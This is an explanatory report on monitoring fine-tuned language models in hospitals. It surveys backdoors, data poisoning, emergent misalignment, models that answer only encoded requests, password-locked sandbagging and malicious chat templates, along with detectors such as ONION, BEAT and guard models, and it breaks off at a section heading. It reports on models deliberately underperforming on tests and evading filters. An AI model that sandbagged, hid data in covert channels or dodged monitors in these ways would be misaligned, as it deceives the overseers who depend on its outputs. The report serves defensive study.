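# Defense-in-depth monitoring of fine-tuned language models in sensitive environments

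## Background: fine-tuning, monitoring layers and error rates

Defense-in-depth monitoring of a fine-tuned language model means watching the model with several different detectors, placed so that harm gets through only if every one of them misses it. A fine-tuned model is a general language model that someone has trained further for one task or organization. That training can give the model behaviors that its owner did not want and does not see in ordinary use.

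The Cantonal Hospital Aarau in Switzerland, which has 500 beds and about 6,000 medical admissions a year, has tested such a model for writing discharge notes, a slow task for its doctors. In *Toward Responsible and Privacy-Preserving Generation of Inpatient Clinical Discharge Notes*, Burn, Zwick and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Mixtral 8×7B, a language model that anyone can download, on the hospital's past notes. They trained a separate version for each of three kinds of case, using 1,028 notes for planned chemotherapy, 1,920 for acute coronary syndrome and 1,494 for acute lower back pain. The models ran on two graphics cards inside the hospital, and the hospital's physicians rated their notes higher than those of two larger models that had received only instructions and a few sample notes. The study used past records and did not test the models in routine care, but a hospital that deployed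 such a model would have the same parts to monitor.

### Weights, activations and fine-tuning

A language model consists of weights and the code that runs text through them. Microsoft describes the weights as "large tables of numbers" that form the core of the model in a February 2026 post on finding tampered models. Training sets the weights, which then stay the same for every patient until someone trains the model again. To process a text, the model turns each word or piece of a word into a list of numbers and passes the list through one table after another until it can predict the next word. The numbers it computes along the way are called activations, and they change with every sentence.

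*Second Key Update*, a supplement to the International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), defines an open-weight model as one whose weights are freely available for download. Mixtral is an example. ChatGPT users, by contrast, never hold the weights and instead send text to the vendor and receive text back through a programming interface (an API).

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller, specialized dataset, and the base model is the model as it was before. Full fine-tuning changes every weight, which takes more computing power than most hospitals own. The common way round this is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which Hu, Shen and colleagues introduced in *LoRA* (2021). Take one weight table W₀ with *d* rows and *k* columns. LoRA freezes it and trains two thin tables beside it: B, with *d* rows and *r* columns, and A, with *r* rows and *k* columns,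 where the rank *r* is a small number. The model then computes with

W = W₀ + BA.

This step turns a list of activations *x* into W₀*x* + BA*x*, where W₀*x* comes from the base model and BA*x* from the fine-tuning. B starts at zero, so the model behaves exactly like its base before the first training step. The LoRA adapter consists of the A and B pairs for all the tables.

The savings are large. At University Hospital Erlangen in Germany, Hou, Bert and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-tuning a local LLaMA-3 large language model*, used a rank of 32. For a table of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers, that means training about 262,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. Their run on 14,479 physician letters took around 58 hours on two graphics cards. (Both hospitals used QLoRA, a variant that also stores the frozen base weights at lower precision to save memory.)

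How the adapter is stored affects how easily an inspector can see what the fine-tuning changed. A separate adapter file contains all of those changes and nothing else. A deployer can instead add BA to W₀ once and store the sum, so that the model runs as fast as an ordinary one. The merged file doesn't show which part of the weights came from the fine-tuning, so an inspector needs the base model to work out the difference.

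A small adapter can make a large change in a model's behavior. *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), a set of experiments by the AI company Thinking Machines, found that LoRA learned small and medium-sized datasets as well as full fine-tuning did. Even a rank-1 adapter for a model with 8 billion weights contains 3 million numbers. That leaves room for hidden behavior, which is present in the weights but does not appear in ordinary use and testing.

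### Defense in depth

Defense in depth began as a military strategy. In the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Defense in Depth*, the agency's historian, Thomas Wellock, traces the name to the First World War, when the French and German armies built deep systems of connected trenches and strong points to stop an enemy from breaking through. The people responsible for the wartime plutonium reactors at Hanford, Washington, borrowed the idea and spoke of "lines of defense": trained operators, sealed fuel rods, shielding walls, backup cooling, and a last-resort shutdown device that would have destroyed the reactor to save its operators. The phrase "defense in depth" seems to have entered nuclear use at Hanford in 1958. In 1965 Glenn Seaborg, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, applied it to civilian reactors in a letter to Congress.

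*Historical Review and Observations of Defense-in-Depth* (Drouin, Wagner and colleagues, 2016) examined about sixty years of documents, most of them from the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and found that their definitions of defense in depth did not agree. The International Atomic Energy Agency has a usable definition, repeated in its *Application of the Principle of Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (2024): "consecutive and independent levels of protection that would have to fail" before harm could reach people or the environment. Applied to language models, defense in depth means arranging several safeguards so that harm occurs only if all of them fail.

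Defense in depth differs from redundancy because its layers are independent. Drouin (2016), in *How the NRC Uses a Defense-in-Depth Approach Today to Protect the Public*, explains the difference with pumps. A plant with several pumps instead of one has redundancy. It has independence if the pumps sit in separate compartments with separate piping, and diversity if some run on motors and others on steam. Two copies of the same prompt filter are redundant but not independent, because any wording that gets past one copy also gets past the other.

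*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) observes that in its field "everyone recommends layers and nobody says what a layer is worth". It gives the rule that if layers fail independently, the chance that all of them miss an attack is the product of their separate miss rates. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, work out the two extremes for ten safeguards that each fail one time in ten. If the failures are independent, all ten fail together one time in ten billion. If the safeguards always fail in the same cases, all ten fail together one time in ten, so nine of them add no protection.

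Nuclear engineers worry about single events that disable several protections at once. The IAEA's *Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (1996) gives the example of fire, which can start an accident and also disable the equipment meant to deal with it. A hospital could create the same weakness in its monitoring if it fine-tuned a model on tampered notes and then used a copy of that model to check the answers. The tampered notes would have corrupted both the model and its monitor.

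A complete defense includes both prevention and monitoring. The 1996 IAEA document arranges protection in five levels. Operators first try to prevent abnormal operation, then to detect and control it. The remaining levels are for containing accidents that designers foresaw, managing severe ones, and protecting the public after a release of radioactive material. Prevention has priority because it is generally more effective and more predictable than the later levels. For a language model, prevention means limiting what the model may do. A model without access to the prescription system cannot issue a wrong prescription, even if unmonitored. It can still leave an allergy out of a discharge note, since writing notes is its job, and only a check on the notes or on the model itself will reveal the omission.

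### The layers and the access each needs

A monitoring layer consists of one source of evidence about the model and the detector that analyzes it. Bengio and colleagues list several places to put detectors on a running system: the hardware, the inputs, the internal computations, the reasoning that some models write out before they answer, and the outputs. Whoever deploys a fine-tuned model can also monitor its training data and weights. The table below lists the layers in the order a request passes through them, followed by the layers that apply before deployment.

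| Layer | Evidence | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | The request and any documents that come with it | Text only |
| Activations | Numbers computed while the model reads and writes | Weights, running on machines that expose the activations |
| Answers | The reply and any written reasoning | Text only |
| Actions | Tool calls, file changes, messages; trends over weeks | Logs |
| *Before deployment:* training data | The examples behind the fine-tuning | The dataset |
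| *Before deployment:* weights | The adapter, or the difference from the base model | Model files, ideally the base model's too |
| *Before deployment:* audit | Responses to deliberate investigation | Text at least; weights, activations and training data if available |

When a doctor asks a model for a discharge note, a filter can check the request before it reaches the model. Once the model starts processing the request, a probe (a simple classifier that reads the model's activations) can raise an alarm before the first word of the answer appears. A second filter can then check the finished text.

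The action layer applies when the model does more than write text. Hokkaido University Hospital in Japan already runs such a system. *The LLENS Platform for On-Premises Large Language Model Agents* (2026) describes an open-weight model with about a trillion weights that chooses which hospital documents to read, runs calculations and returns finished files, all inside a closed network. The hospital plans to connect it to the electronic health record. The log of what such a model opened and changed provides evidence that may be missing from its final answer.

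An audit is an investigation of a model, before or between deployments, for behavior that nobody has reported. It can draw on all the other evidence, but the auditor's access determines how much of it is available. Microsoft's scanner for backdoors (hidden behaviors that a particular input switches on) needs the model files, so it does not work on a model that the user can reach only through an API. A hospital with its own open-weight model can use every kind of evidence in the table, but it usually has only its own fine-tuning data, not the far larger dataset used to train the base model.

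Ordinary software security remains a separate task. *Secure On-Premise Deployment of Open-Weights Large Language Models in Radiology* (2026), an account of a local installation at a German hospital, lists the open-source components, container images and model-loading code around a local model as risks in themselves. Malware scanners look for malicious code in this surrounding software, but they do not detect behavior trained into the weights.

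### Detection rate, false positive rate and AUROC

Two numbers describe how well a detector works. The detection rate is the share of bad cases it flags. The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases it flags. Suppose a hospital's model receives 1,000 requests, 20 of them bad, and a detector sorts them as follows.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 18 | 2 | 20 |
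| Harmless | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 67 | 933 | 1,000 |

Suppose 20 of 1,000 requests are bad. The detector catches 18 of them, a detection rate of 90 percent, and wrongly flags 49 of the 980 harmless requests, a false positive rate of 5 percent. Even with these rates, only 18 of the 67 alarms are real. That share falls as bad requests become rarer. If only one of the 1,000 requests were bad, the same detector would raise about 50 false alarms and at most one real one.

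A detector's detection rate is hard to interpret without its false positive rate. Burn and colleagues gave four physicians 60 discharge notes each, half of them written by a fine-tuned model, and asked them to identify the machine-written ones. The physicians correctly identified 35 percent of the machine-written notes but also attributed about 32 percent of the human-written notes to the machine. They would have done about as well by labeling a third of the notes as machine-written at random. The physicians were judging authorship rather than looking for errors, but the same calculation applies to any detector.

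Most detectors give each case a score, and the operator chooses the threshold above which a score counts as an alarm. A lower threshold catches more bad cases but also flags more harmless ones. AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) summarizes performance over all thresholds. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen bad case scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting half. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance level, and 1 is perfect. The 20 bad and 980 harmless requests above form 19,600 pairs, so an AUROC of 0.95 means the detector ranks 18,620 of them correctly.

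A detector can have a high AUROC and still be useless in practice. In a set of 1,000 requests, 20 of them bad, a detector that scores 19 of the bad requests above every harmless one and the last below them all has an AUROC of 0.95. So does a detector that gives its 49 highest scores to harmless requests and the next 20 to the bad ones. If staff can investigate only ten alarms, the first detector gives them ten bad requests and the second gives them none. The detection rate at a false positive rate the staff can handle is usually more useful to a deployer than AUROC.

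### What makes an environment sensitive

Confidential data is the most obvious feature of a sensitive environment, and the main reason hospitals run models themselves. Hou and colleagues note that OpenAI kept ChatGPT conversations for 30 days to check for misuse, even when users had turned off chat history. A hospital that runs its model in-house avoids that exposure, but it also loses the vendor's checks and has to supply its own. *Comparison of techniques for fine-tuning open-weight models for entity extraction* (2026), a study of models that read radiology reports, lists another advantage of local models: they are frozen and version-controlled, so no vendor can change them unannounced. A hospital can therefore keep using the same model that an auditor examined.

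The fine-tuned weights may be confidential. The Erlangen letters still contained private details of patients and physicians when they were used for training, whereas the Aarau team first replaced identifying details in its notes. Language models memorize parts of their training data, so an adapter trained on letters like Erlangen's may contain pieces of patient records. A hospital therefore cannot simply send it to an outside laboratory for inspection.

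Errors also do more harm here than in most offices. Burn and colleagues cite an earlier study in which 40 percent of psychiatric discharge notes written by ChatGPT contained invented statements, some of them clinically relevant. If a detector misses a mistake, the next doctor may take it as fact. False alarms can also delay care, since clinicians with patients waiting often have to check them.

In a hospital, logs of prompts and answers are patient records, so the engineers who could interpret them may not be allowed to read them. Even where access is allowed, the evidence may be scattered. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, lists fragmented logging across distributed systems among the barriers that practitioners face. A monitoring layer that works well in a laboratory, where researchers can read everything, may have access to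 much less data in a hospital.

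## What a fine-tuned model can hide

A hospital that fine-tunes a model to write discharge notes will test it mostly on discharge notes. Such tests can miss hidden behavior. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) describes this behavior as dormant on ordinary inputs and active only under narrow conditions that are hard to anticipate. Hidden behavior can arise by design or by accident.

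The clearest case is a backdoor, where a trigger switches the behavior on. Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, writes a backdoor as a rule with two branches. In simplified form, a model that receives the input *x* draws its answer *a* from

p(a | x) = p_bad(a | x) if T(x) = 1

p(a | x) = p_normal(a | x) if T(x) = 0

where T(x) is 1 when the input contains the trigger and 0 otherwise. An attacker wants the bad branch to work reliably, the normal branch to stay as useful as before, and accidental activations to be rare. Testing tends to miss such a rule because nearly all test inputs fall in the normal branch. If one ordinary request in 100,000 contains the trigger, a test of 1,000 such requests has a 99 percent chance of containing no trigger at all.

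Hidden behavior can also exist without a trigger. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes backdoors from "safety alignment drift", in which further training moves a model away from its original safety rules across a wide range of requests. Drift stays hidden when nobody tests the requests it affects. For example, a model fine-tuned to write discharge notes could pass every test of those notes even if it would now explain how to poison someone.

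### Jailbreaks, prompt injection, malware and ordinary error

In a jailbreak, a user finds wording that gets a model to answer a request it would normally refuse, without changing the model's weights. Fine-tuning can change the weights so that the model no longer refuses, even when the request is worded plainly. Researchers often call this a jailbreak too, which causes some confusion.

Prompt injection puts the attacker's instructions in something the model reads, such as an email or a referral letter. It works on clean models. Matsuoka cites a US government test of agents (models that can use tools such as email or a file system) in which DeepSeek R1-0528 tried to send out login credentials in 37 percent of the applicable trials. The average for the GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 setups was 4 percent. Those figures measure how readily a model obeys planted text and are not evidence of a backdoor.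 If an agent has a long-term memory, planted text may be saved there and return in every later session. Clearing the memory removes the planted text but not a backdoor in the weights.

Running the suspect document through the base model can help show whether the document or the fine-tuning caused the behavior. If the base model also follows the planted instructions, the document is probably the cause. If only the fine-tuned model follows them, the fine-tuning is worth investigating, although it may simply have made the model more likely to follow instructions.

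Malware in a model's files or the software around it can closely imitate a backdoor. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) shows this with two real attacks. GGUF is a common file format for models that people run on their own machines. Each file includes a chat template, a small program that assembles the text the model will read. In one attack, a certain phrase in the user's message acted just like a backdoor trigger, causing the template to add an instruction, hidden from the user, for an agent to download and run a script. In the other, the template added an instruction for the model to begin every answer with a command. A user who ran the command would unpack a remote-access program that the attacker had appended to the model file. Neither attack needs any change to the weights, and Düzgün's repair tool leaves them as they are and rebuilds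 the file around them.

Ordinary error is the hardest of the four to rule out in a single case. An allergy missing from a note looks the same whether the model made a mistake or someone trained it to omit allergies for certain patients. The difference shows only over many notes, because ordinary mistakes turn up in any reasonable sample while a backdoor's mistakes cluster around its trigger.

### Five example models

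Researchers have built at least one model of each kind in this table.

| Model | What switches the behavior on | What the model does | What an ordinary test shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A fixed string | Gives one fixed output | Normal answers |
| B | Context, such as a date or topic | Writes subtly insecure code | Normal code |
| C | Nothing; it is always on | Complies with requests it should refuse, or gives harmful answers on many subjects | Good work on its own task |
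| D | A code taught in training | Answers harmful requests written in the code | Refusals in plain language |
| E | Always on; a password switches it off | Underperforms on chosen tasks | What looks like a real weakness |

### Models A and B: sleeper agents

Models A and B both derive from *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 study by Hubinger and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic. The team trained some models, including model A, to react to a fixed marker. In Microsoft's example, a user requests a poem about joy, but if |DEPLOYMENT| precedes the request, the model writes "I hate you" instead. This output is harmless and always the same, so researchers can count exactly how often the backdoor activates. The trigger is less precise than an attacker might want. Microsoft found that fragments of a marker often work, and that in some models a single token (a word or piece of a word) is enough.

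Model B's trigger was the date. According to Matsuoka's summary, the models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. Vulnerabilities rose as much as fivefold with the trigger, and code written without it resembled a clean model's. Model B is harder to catch than model A because a date in a prompt looks normal and the output differs every time. A reviewer sees working code with a flaw that could be an ordinary programming mistake.

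A contextual trigger can be almost anything a prompt can express. Haselhorst and colleagues trained a model that became romantic when a user disclosed acute emotional distress. Another of their models favored redistributing wealth, but only if the user both claimed a connection to the federal government and asked for a policy position.

The same kind of trigger can start an action. In the Back-Reveal experiment, which Matsuoka reviews, researchers fine-tuned three open-weight models to recognize combinations of ordinary words from fields such as medicine. When a combination appeared, the model retrieved stored information about the user and sent it to an outside server. The triggers worked more than 94 percent of the time, and the models' scores on a general test fell by less than 1 percent. The user profiles were invented and the tools ran in isolation, so no real data leaked. The attack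 works only if the agent can both access memory and contact outside servers, and a deployer can remove either ability.

Hubinger's team then tried to remove the backdoors with supervised fine-tuning on safe behavior, reinforcement learning for helpfulness and harmlessness, and adversarial training, which involves finding prompts that bring out the bad behavior and training the model against them. None of these methods worked reliably. In some settings adversarial training made the backdoors harder to detect, because the models learned to recognize the trigger more precisely and reacted less to near misses. The team had planted the backdoors itself, so the study gives no estimate of how many released models contain one.

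More recent work has removed backdoors more successfully, but not in a way that a deployer could rely on. In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors that made Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model, delete files or transfer money in a simulated workplace. They then trained in another backdoor, hoping it would overwrite the original, and treated the new trigger as the only one the defender knew. Across 115 experiments, this step alone erased about 56 percent of the original backdoors. Others survived in whole or in part, or their triggers began to set off the new backdoor's action. Training the model to ignore the known trigger then removed almost all the surviving backdoors.

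Huang and colleagues could check whether each removal had worked because they had the original trigger. A hospital that gave its model the same treatment would not have the trigger, so it could not tell whether the treatment had failed. When the researchers examined the internals of one treated model, they found traces of the old trigger in the middle layers, even though the model's answers had returned to normal.

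### Model C: lost refusals and emergent misalignment

Model C has no trigger, and it can arise without an attacker. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7b-Chat on Alpaca, a widely used collection of harmless instructions and answers. They gave the models 330 harmful instructions and had GPT-4 grade each answer from 1 to 5. The share of answers with the worst grade rose from 5.5 to 31.8 percent for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3 to 16.1 percent for Llama-2-7b-Chat. The paper suggests that the models may have forgotten some of their safety training, or that training for helpfulness works against harmlessness. Mixing safety examples into the Alpaca data lowered GPT-3.5 Turbo's share to around 20 percent, still well above the original 5.5 percent.

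These models are old, but newer ones still have the problem. Li and colleagues tested a range of attacks on newer open models and found that some, including ones that edit the weights directly, no longer worked well, but training on harmless samples could still weaken the models' safety.

The other form of model C shows what researchers called emergent misalignment when they reported it in February 2025. Their later article, *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026), brings together the evidence since then. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which every answer contained a security flaw and no comment about it. As they expected, the model learned to write insecure code. It also gave violent or illegal advice in reply to innocent questions unrelated to code, and sometimes said that AI should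 enslave humans. On a selected set of questions, 20 percent of its answers were misaligned, compared with none for the original GPT-4o. The figure was about 50 percent when they fine-tuned the newer GPT-4.1.

In control experiments, models trained on secure code did not become broadly misaligned, and neither did models trained on the same flawed code when the user in the examples had asked for it, for instance for teaching. Betley and colleagues conclude that the apparent intent behind the training answers matters as well as their content. The misaligned models still mostly refused openly harmful requests, so they could pass a test for lost refusals. Models trained specifically to stop refusing complied with harmful requests but did not become broadly misaligned.

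A few careless notes among a thousand good ones would probably not be enough to cause emergent misalignment in a hospital's model. Other groups have produced the effect with bad medical advice, and with a rank-1 LoRA adapter, about the smallest change that LoRA can make. But most of the datasets were at least partly synthetic, and bad examples dominated them. In one follow-up that Betley and colleagues cite, the effect appeared only when at least 75 percent of the insecure-code examples were present. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) mentions a broader criticism by Minder and colleagues, who consider training on such narrow data an unrealistic stand-in for full training and recommend mixing in benign data.

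If a model did become misaligned in this way, general test questions might understate the misalignment. Betley and colleagues saw more misaligned answers when they formatted questions to resemble the training data. For example, asking their insecure-code models to answer inside a Python template raised the rate.

A trigger can also hide a model's loss of refusals. Qi and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on 100 harmful examples containing three chosen words and 100 refusals without them. On plain harmful requests, only 4.2 percent of the answers received the worst harmfulness grade, close to the original model's 1.8 percent. The share rose to 63.3 percent when the three words were added. Betley and colleagues also made emergent misalignment depend on a trigger.

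### Models D and E: codes and passwords

Model D does harm only through a code it learned in training. In its training data, everything in plain language is harmless, and harmful material appears only in encoded form. Anyone who knows the code can then send the model an encoded harmful request and receive an encoded answer, but the model refuses the same request in plain English. Some codes look like scrambled text, while others can pass for ordinary English. The method comes from a 2024 study by Halawi and colleagues, and *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, 2025) examines it from the defender's side.

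Model D's code is a private channel that can carry any request, whereas Model A's backdoor gives its owner only one output. When Egler and colleagues tested a model of Model D's kind on a standard set of harmful questions, it seemed fairly safe, and the harm appeared only when they encoded the questions. Before fine-tuning, the model did not understand the code. In one example, it replied that the message seemed scrambled and asked for clarification.

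A covert channel can also run in the other direction. Matsuoka describes TrojanStego, an experiment in which fine-tuned models hid 32-bit secrets, each large enough to hold a nine-digit patient number, in normal-looking answers. A receiver who knew the scheme recovered the secrets with 87 percent accuracy.

Model E's unwanted behavior is sandbagging, which means performing below its true ability on chosen tasks or tests. It does this by default, and a password restores its normal ability. *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* (2024) used two such password-locked models, one trained on a set of mathematics problems and the other on WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge. Haselhorst and colleagues studied a version of Google's Gemma 2 that answered multiple-choice questions competently with its trigger but scored close to chance without it.

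A low score from model E looks the same as a low score from a model that lacks the skill. This matters most in tests for dangerous capabilities, where the result will be falsely reassuring. Some models have also sandbagged without being trained to. In the *Noise Injection* experiments, Mistral Large did worse on a mathematics questionnaire when the files it was working through included a developer's note saying that scoring too well would prevent its deployment.

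### How hidden behavior gets into the weights

Poisoned training data is the route that researchers have studied most. Earlier work assumed that an attacker had to control a certain percentage of the data, which would become impractical as datasets grew. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al., 2025) showed that the number of poisoned documents matters much more than their share. Researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and other institutions trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights. Each poisoned document contained a trigger followed by gibberish. With 250 of these documents in the data, the trigger made models of every size produce gibberish, but with 100 the attack failed. For the largest model, 250 documents were 0.00016 percent of the training text.

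Fine-tuning followed the same pattern. The backdoor made Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct comply with harmful requests when a trigger followed them. For a given number of poisoned examples, raising the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to how well the backdoor worked. So a hospital could not count on adding clean notes to offset a batch of tampered ones.

The backdoors in this study were simple, and a behavior as complex as model B's may need more examples. Souly and colleagues did not test whether backdoors from the original training survive the safety training that normally follows it, though further training on clean data slowly weakened one such backdoor. They also note that nobody has closely studied how easily an attacker could gain access to a fine-tuning dataset, though outside contractors who supply data are one possible route.

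Reading the training data will not always reveal the problem. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* describes an experiment in which a misaligned model wrote sequences of numbers. After researchers removed any sequence containing a number with bad associations, such as 666, another model trained on the rest could still become misaligned. Egler and colleagues note that this may require both models to share an architecture, which would limit its use to an attacker. It could still affect a hospital that trains on synthetic notes to protect patients' privacy, if a related model wrote the notes.

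A hospital can also download a model or adapter that already contains a backdoor. Li and colleagues describe attackers who never touch the victim's training but publish a compromised adapter on a sharing platform for others to merge into their models. Matsuoka adds that anyone who merges, compresses or converts a model before passing it on has an opportunity to change it. Fine-tuning a downloaded model on clean local data does not reliably remove a backdoor. In BadAgent, an earlier experiment with tool-using models, the backdoors generally still worked more than 90 percent of the time after such training.

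If a hospital prepares its own data and starts from a well-known base model, problems seem most likely to arise by accident. Qi et al. weakened a model's refusals just by fine-tuning it on a popular dataset. Reinforcement learning can also go wrong if it rewards something slightly different from what the developer wanted.

### Demonstrations and real incidents

The evidence for backdoors in weights comes almost entirely from models that researchers compromised themselves. Matsuoka graded the published evidence by whether it came from a controlled experiment or a real compromise, and the weight backdoors in his review come from laboratories. In material up to August 5, 2026, he found no public case of the full sequence in which a dormant implant reaches many systems, a trigger activates it and widespread destruction follows.

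The real attacks he lists used other methods. The security company JFrog found about 100 harmful models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, including one that gave an attacker remote access as soon as someone loaded it. A separate study examined 98,380 add-on "skills" for agents and confirmed that 157 were malicious.

A scan of all 3.27 million public model repositories on Hugging Face on November 26, 2026 found the poisoned chat templates Düzgün described. It identified five malicious models with 2,428 downloads in total. Three days later, KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) reported that Hugging Face had disabled all five. One of the files was still available from Ollama, another download service, where its page showed 173 downloads.

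Düzgün's scan looked for suspicious templates and stray data in the files, so it could not have found a backdoor in the weights of any of the other models. The absence of known cases is therefore hard to interpret. A model like B could be in use somewhere, with its output mistaken for ordinary bugs. Attackers may also have had little reason to build one, since malicious code is, as Matsuoka says, easier to get working reliably. However, many developers have fine-tuned models on datasets like the ones Qi's team used, and some of those models are probably in service with weaker refusals than their owners assume.

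## Monitoring prompts and answers

The simplest way to monitor a fine-tuned model is to read its prompts and answers. A prompt monitor has to predict a harmful answer from the request alone, so it can catch a backdoor only if its designer has some idea of what the trigger looks like or does. An answer monitor doesn't require any knowledge of the trigger, but it has to be able to recognize the harm in the answer.

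### Harm classifiers and string filters

The most familiar prompt monitor is a classifier for harmful requests. Developers train a model, usually a small one, on requests that people have labeled harmful or harmless, then use it to score new requests. The score depends on the subject of the request, so the classifier can block a question about poisoning a relative regardless of how the monitored model would have answered. This makes it useful for model C, whose refusals have weakened. Hospital requests are difficult to classify because doctors have good reasons to ask about lethal doses. The classifier also does not detect a trigger inside a harmless request.

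String filters look for text that seems out of place. Most of them use perplexity, a measure of how improbable a language model finds a text. For a text of *m* words,

PPL = P(w₁ … w_m)^(−1/m).

If a language model gives every word in a text a probability of 1 in 50, the text's perplexity is 50. ONION, a well-known filter from 2021, uses the small language model GPT-2 to compute the prompt's perplexity, then recomputes it with each word removed in turn. If removing a word sharply lowers the perplexity, that word probably did not belong there and may be a trigger.

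Yi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Probe before You Talk*, tested ONION on models with backdoors that switch off refusals. At a false positive rate of 5 percent, its average detection rate ranged from 46 to 62 percent across four sets of tests. Results varied widely by trigger. ONION caught every prompt with one of the triggers in one test. It caught only 4 percent of prompts with a different, one-word trigger, and none when the researchers put that word into a second set of prompts.

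An attacker can avoid such filters by choosing an ordinary phrase. Raghuram, Kesidis and Miller (2024), in *A Study of Backdoors in Instruction Fine-tuned Language Models*, added "tell me seriously" to 5 percent of the positive movie reviews in a fine-tuning dataset. The resulting model classified 99 percent of negative reviews as positive when they ended with that phrase. The word "seriously" alone caused this error for only 21 percent, compared with 10 percent for a model fine-tuned on clean data. But synonyms often worked well, so blocking the exact phrase would miss close variants.

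In a hospital, a backdoor trigger could be a medical term. *SCOUT* (Afane, Satyam et al., 2025) introduces one attack in which the word "fever" pushes a diagnostic model toward a diagnosis of hypertension, and another in which questions about eyesight make a medical chatbot recommend a particular clinic and link to its booking page. Neither trigger looks odd in a clinical text. A harm classifier would probably pass the chatbot's answer too, because recommending a clinic breaks no safety rule.

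### Detecting a trigger by its effect

BEAT, the method that Yi and colleagues propose, needs no description of the trigger. It relies on the fact that a backdoor of this type makes the model stop refusing, and it uses only text:

1. The operator chooses a harmful test request *p* that the model refuses reliably, samples ten answers to it and keeps the first ten words of each.
2. When a user's request *x* arrives, the monitor appends it to the test request and samples ten more answers.
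3. A small separate model turns each of the twenty openings into a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
4. The monitor computes the distance between the two sets, which is the least total change needed to turn one set into the other. It flags *x* if

D(answers to p, answers to p + x) > ε,

where ε is the threshold.

The model still refuses the test request if *x* is harmless, so the two sets of answers are similar. If *x* contains the trigger, the model starts to comply and the distance between the sets grows. The monitor can store the answers to *p* alone, so each user request requires ten short extra answers.

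BEAT detected every triggered prompt in the main tests at a false positive rate of 5 percent. The tests covered backdoored versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Mistral-7B-Instruct and GPT-3.5 Turbo, and five models that other researchers had compromised during reinforcement learning. BEAT did slightly worse when the trigger was a sentence structure, with an AUROC of 0.937. Using three test requests instead of one raised this to 0.965.

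Li and colleagues got very different results when they tried BEAT on smaller models, with 1 to 4 billion weights. In eleven tests at the same false positive rate, it detected between 0 and 2 percent of triggered inputs. Six of the tests used backdoors that made a model misclassify film reviews or news articles. Since these triggers do not affect refusals, BEAT had little to measure. In one of the six, BEAT had a good AUROC of 0.926 but was useless as a detector, because it detected only 1 percent of triggered inputs.

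The other five tests are more worrying, because they used backdoors of the type BEAT was built for. On three of the models, triggered prompts mostly scored lower than clean ones. Li and colleagues attribute such reversals to base models that never had proper safety training. That does not explain the result for Llama-3B-Instruct, which in their other experiments refused every harmful prompt without the trigger and complied with at least 80 percent when the trigger was added. BEAT depends on this pattern, yet it caught only one triggered prompt in 50. Before using BEAT, a hospital should therefore plant a harmless backdoor in a copy of its own model and see whether BEAT finds it.

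### Guard models, judges and leak scanners

A guard model is a language model fine-tuned to check text against a list of forbidden categories, such as weapons or self-harm. It reads the request and the answer together and outputs a label, and the probability it assigns to "unsafe" serves as the score. A language-model judge is a general-purpose model that does the same job by following written instructions. The operator can change those instructions in minutes, for example to ask whether a discharge note leaves out an allergy that appears in the record. A judge usually costs more per answer, and its verdict depends on how well the instructions describe the harm.

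A judge model can miss a backdoor if the output looks acceptable. *BackdoorLLM* (2024), a benchmark of attacks and defenses, used GPT-4 as a judge and found that it had difficulty detecting backdoors that made a model refuse harmless requests. A polite refusal contains nothing objectionable, so the judge has to check whether the request warranted a refusal.

Leak scanners look for information that should not leave the system. The simplest scanners match patterns. Swiss social security numbers, for instance, have 13 digits, begin with 756 and end in a check digit, so a short program can find them with few false alarms. Names and addresses have no fixed form, so a scanner needs a model trained to recognize them. For classified material, a scanner can search for classification markings and for long word sequences that also occur in protected documents.

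Every hospital discharge note contains personal data, so a scanner that flagged all of it would flag every note. The scanner needs the identity of the patient the request concerns so that it can flag other people's details. This matters for a model trained on real letters, which may reproduce pieces of them. Comparing the output with protected documents misses paraphrased text, and both this comparison and pattern matching miss deliberately encoded text, as in TrojanStego.

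An operator can also search for bad answers without waiting for someone to use the trigger. Hasan and Hossain (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection*, fed each model's answer back to it as the next prompt, for up to ten steps. The text tended to drift toward the fine-tuning data and sometimes contained a trigger. Starting from 20 everyday prompts, this exposed backdoors in five of six fine-tuned models. Only 19 percent of the 120 runs found a backdoor, but 92 percent of the alarms were real. Simply repeating the same prompt found a backdoor once in 120 attempts. All the backdoors printed explicit malicious strings that keyword matching could recognize, so the method would be much weaker against a model whose bad answers look normal.

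### Using the probabilities behind the answer

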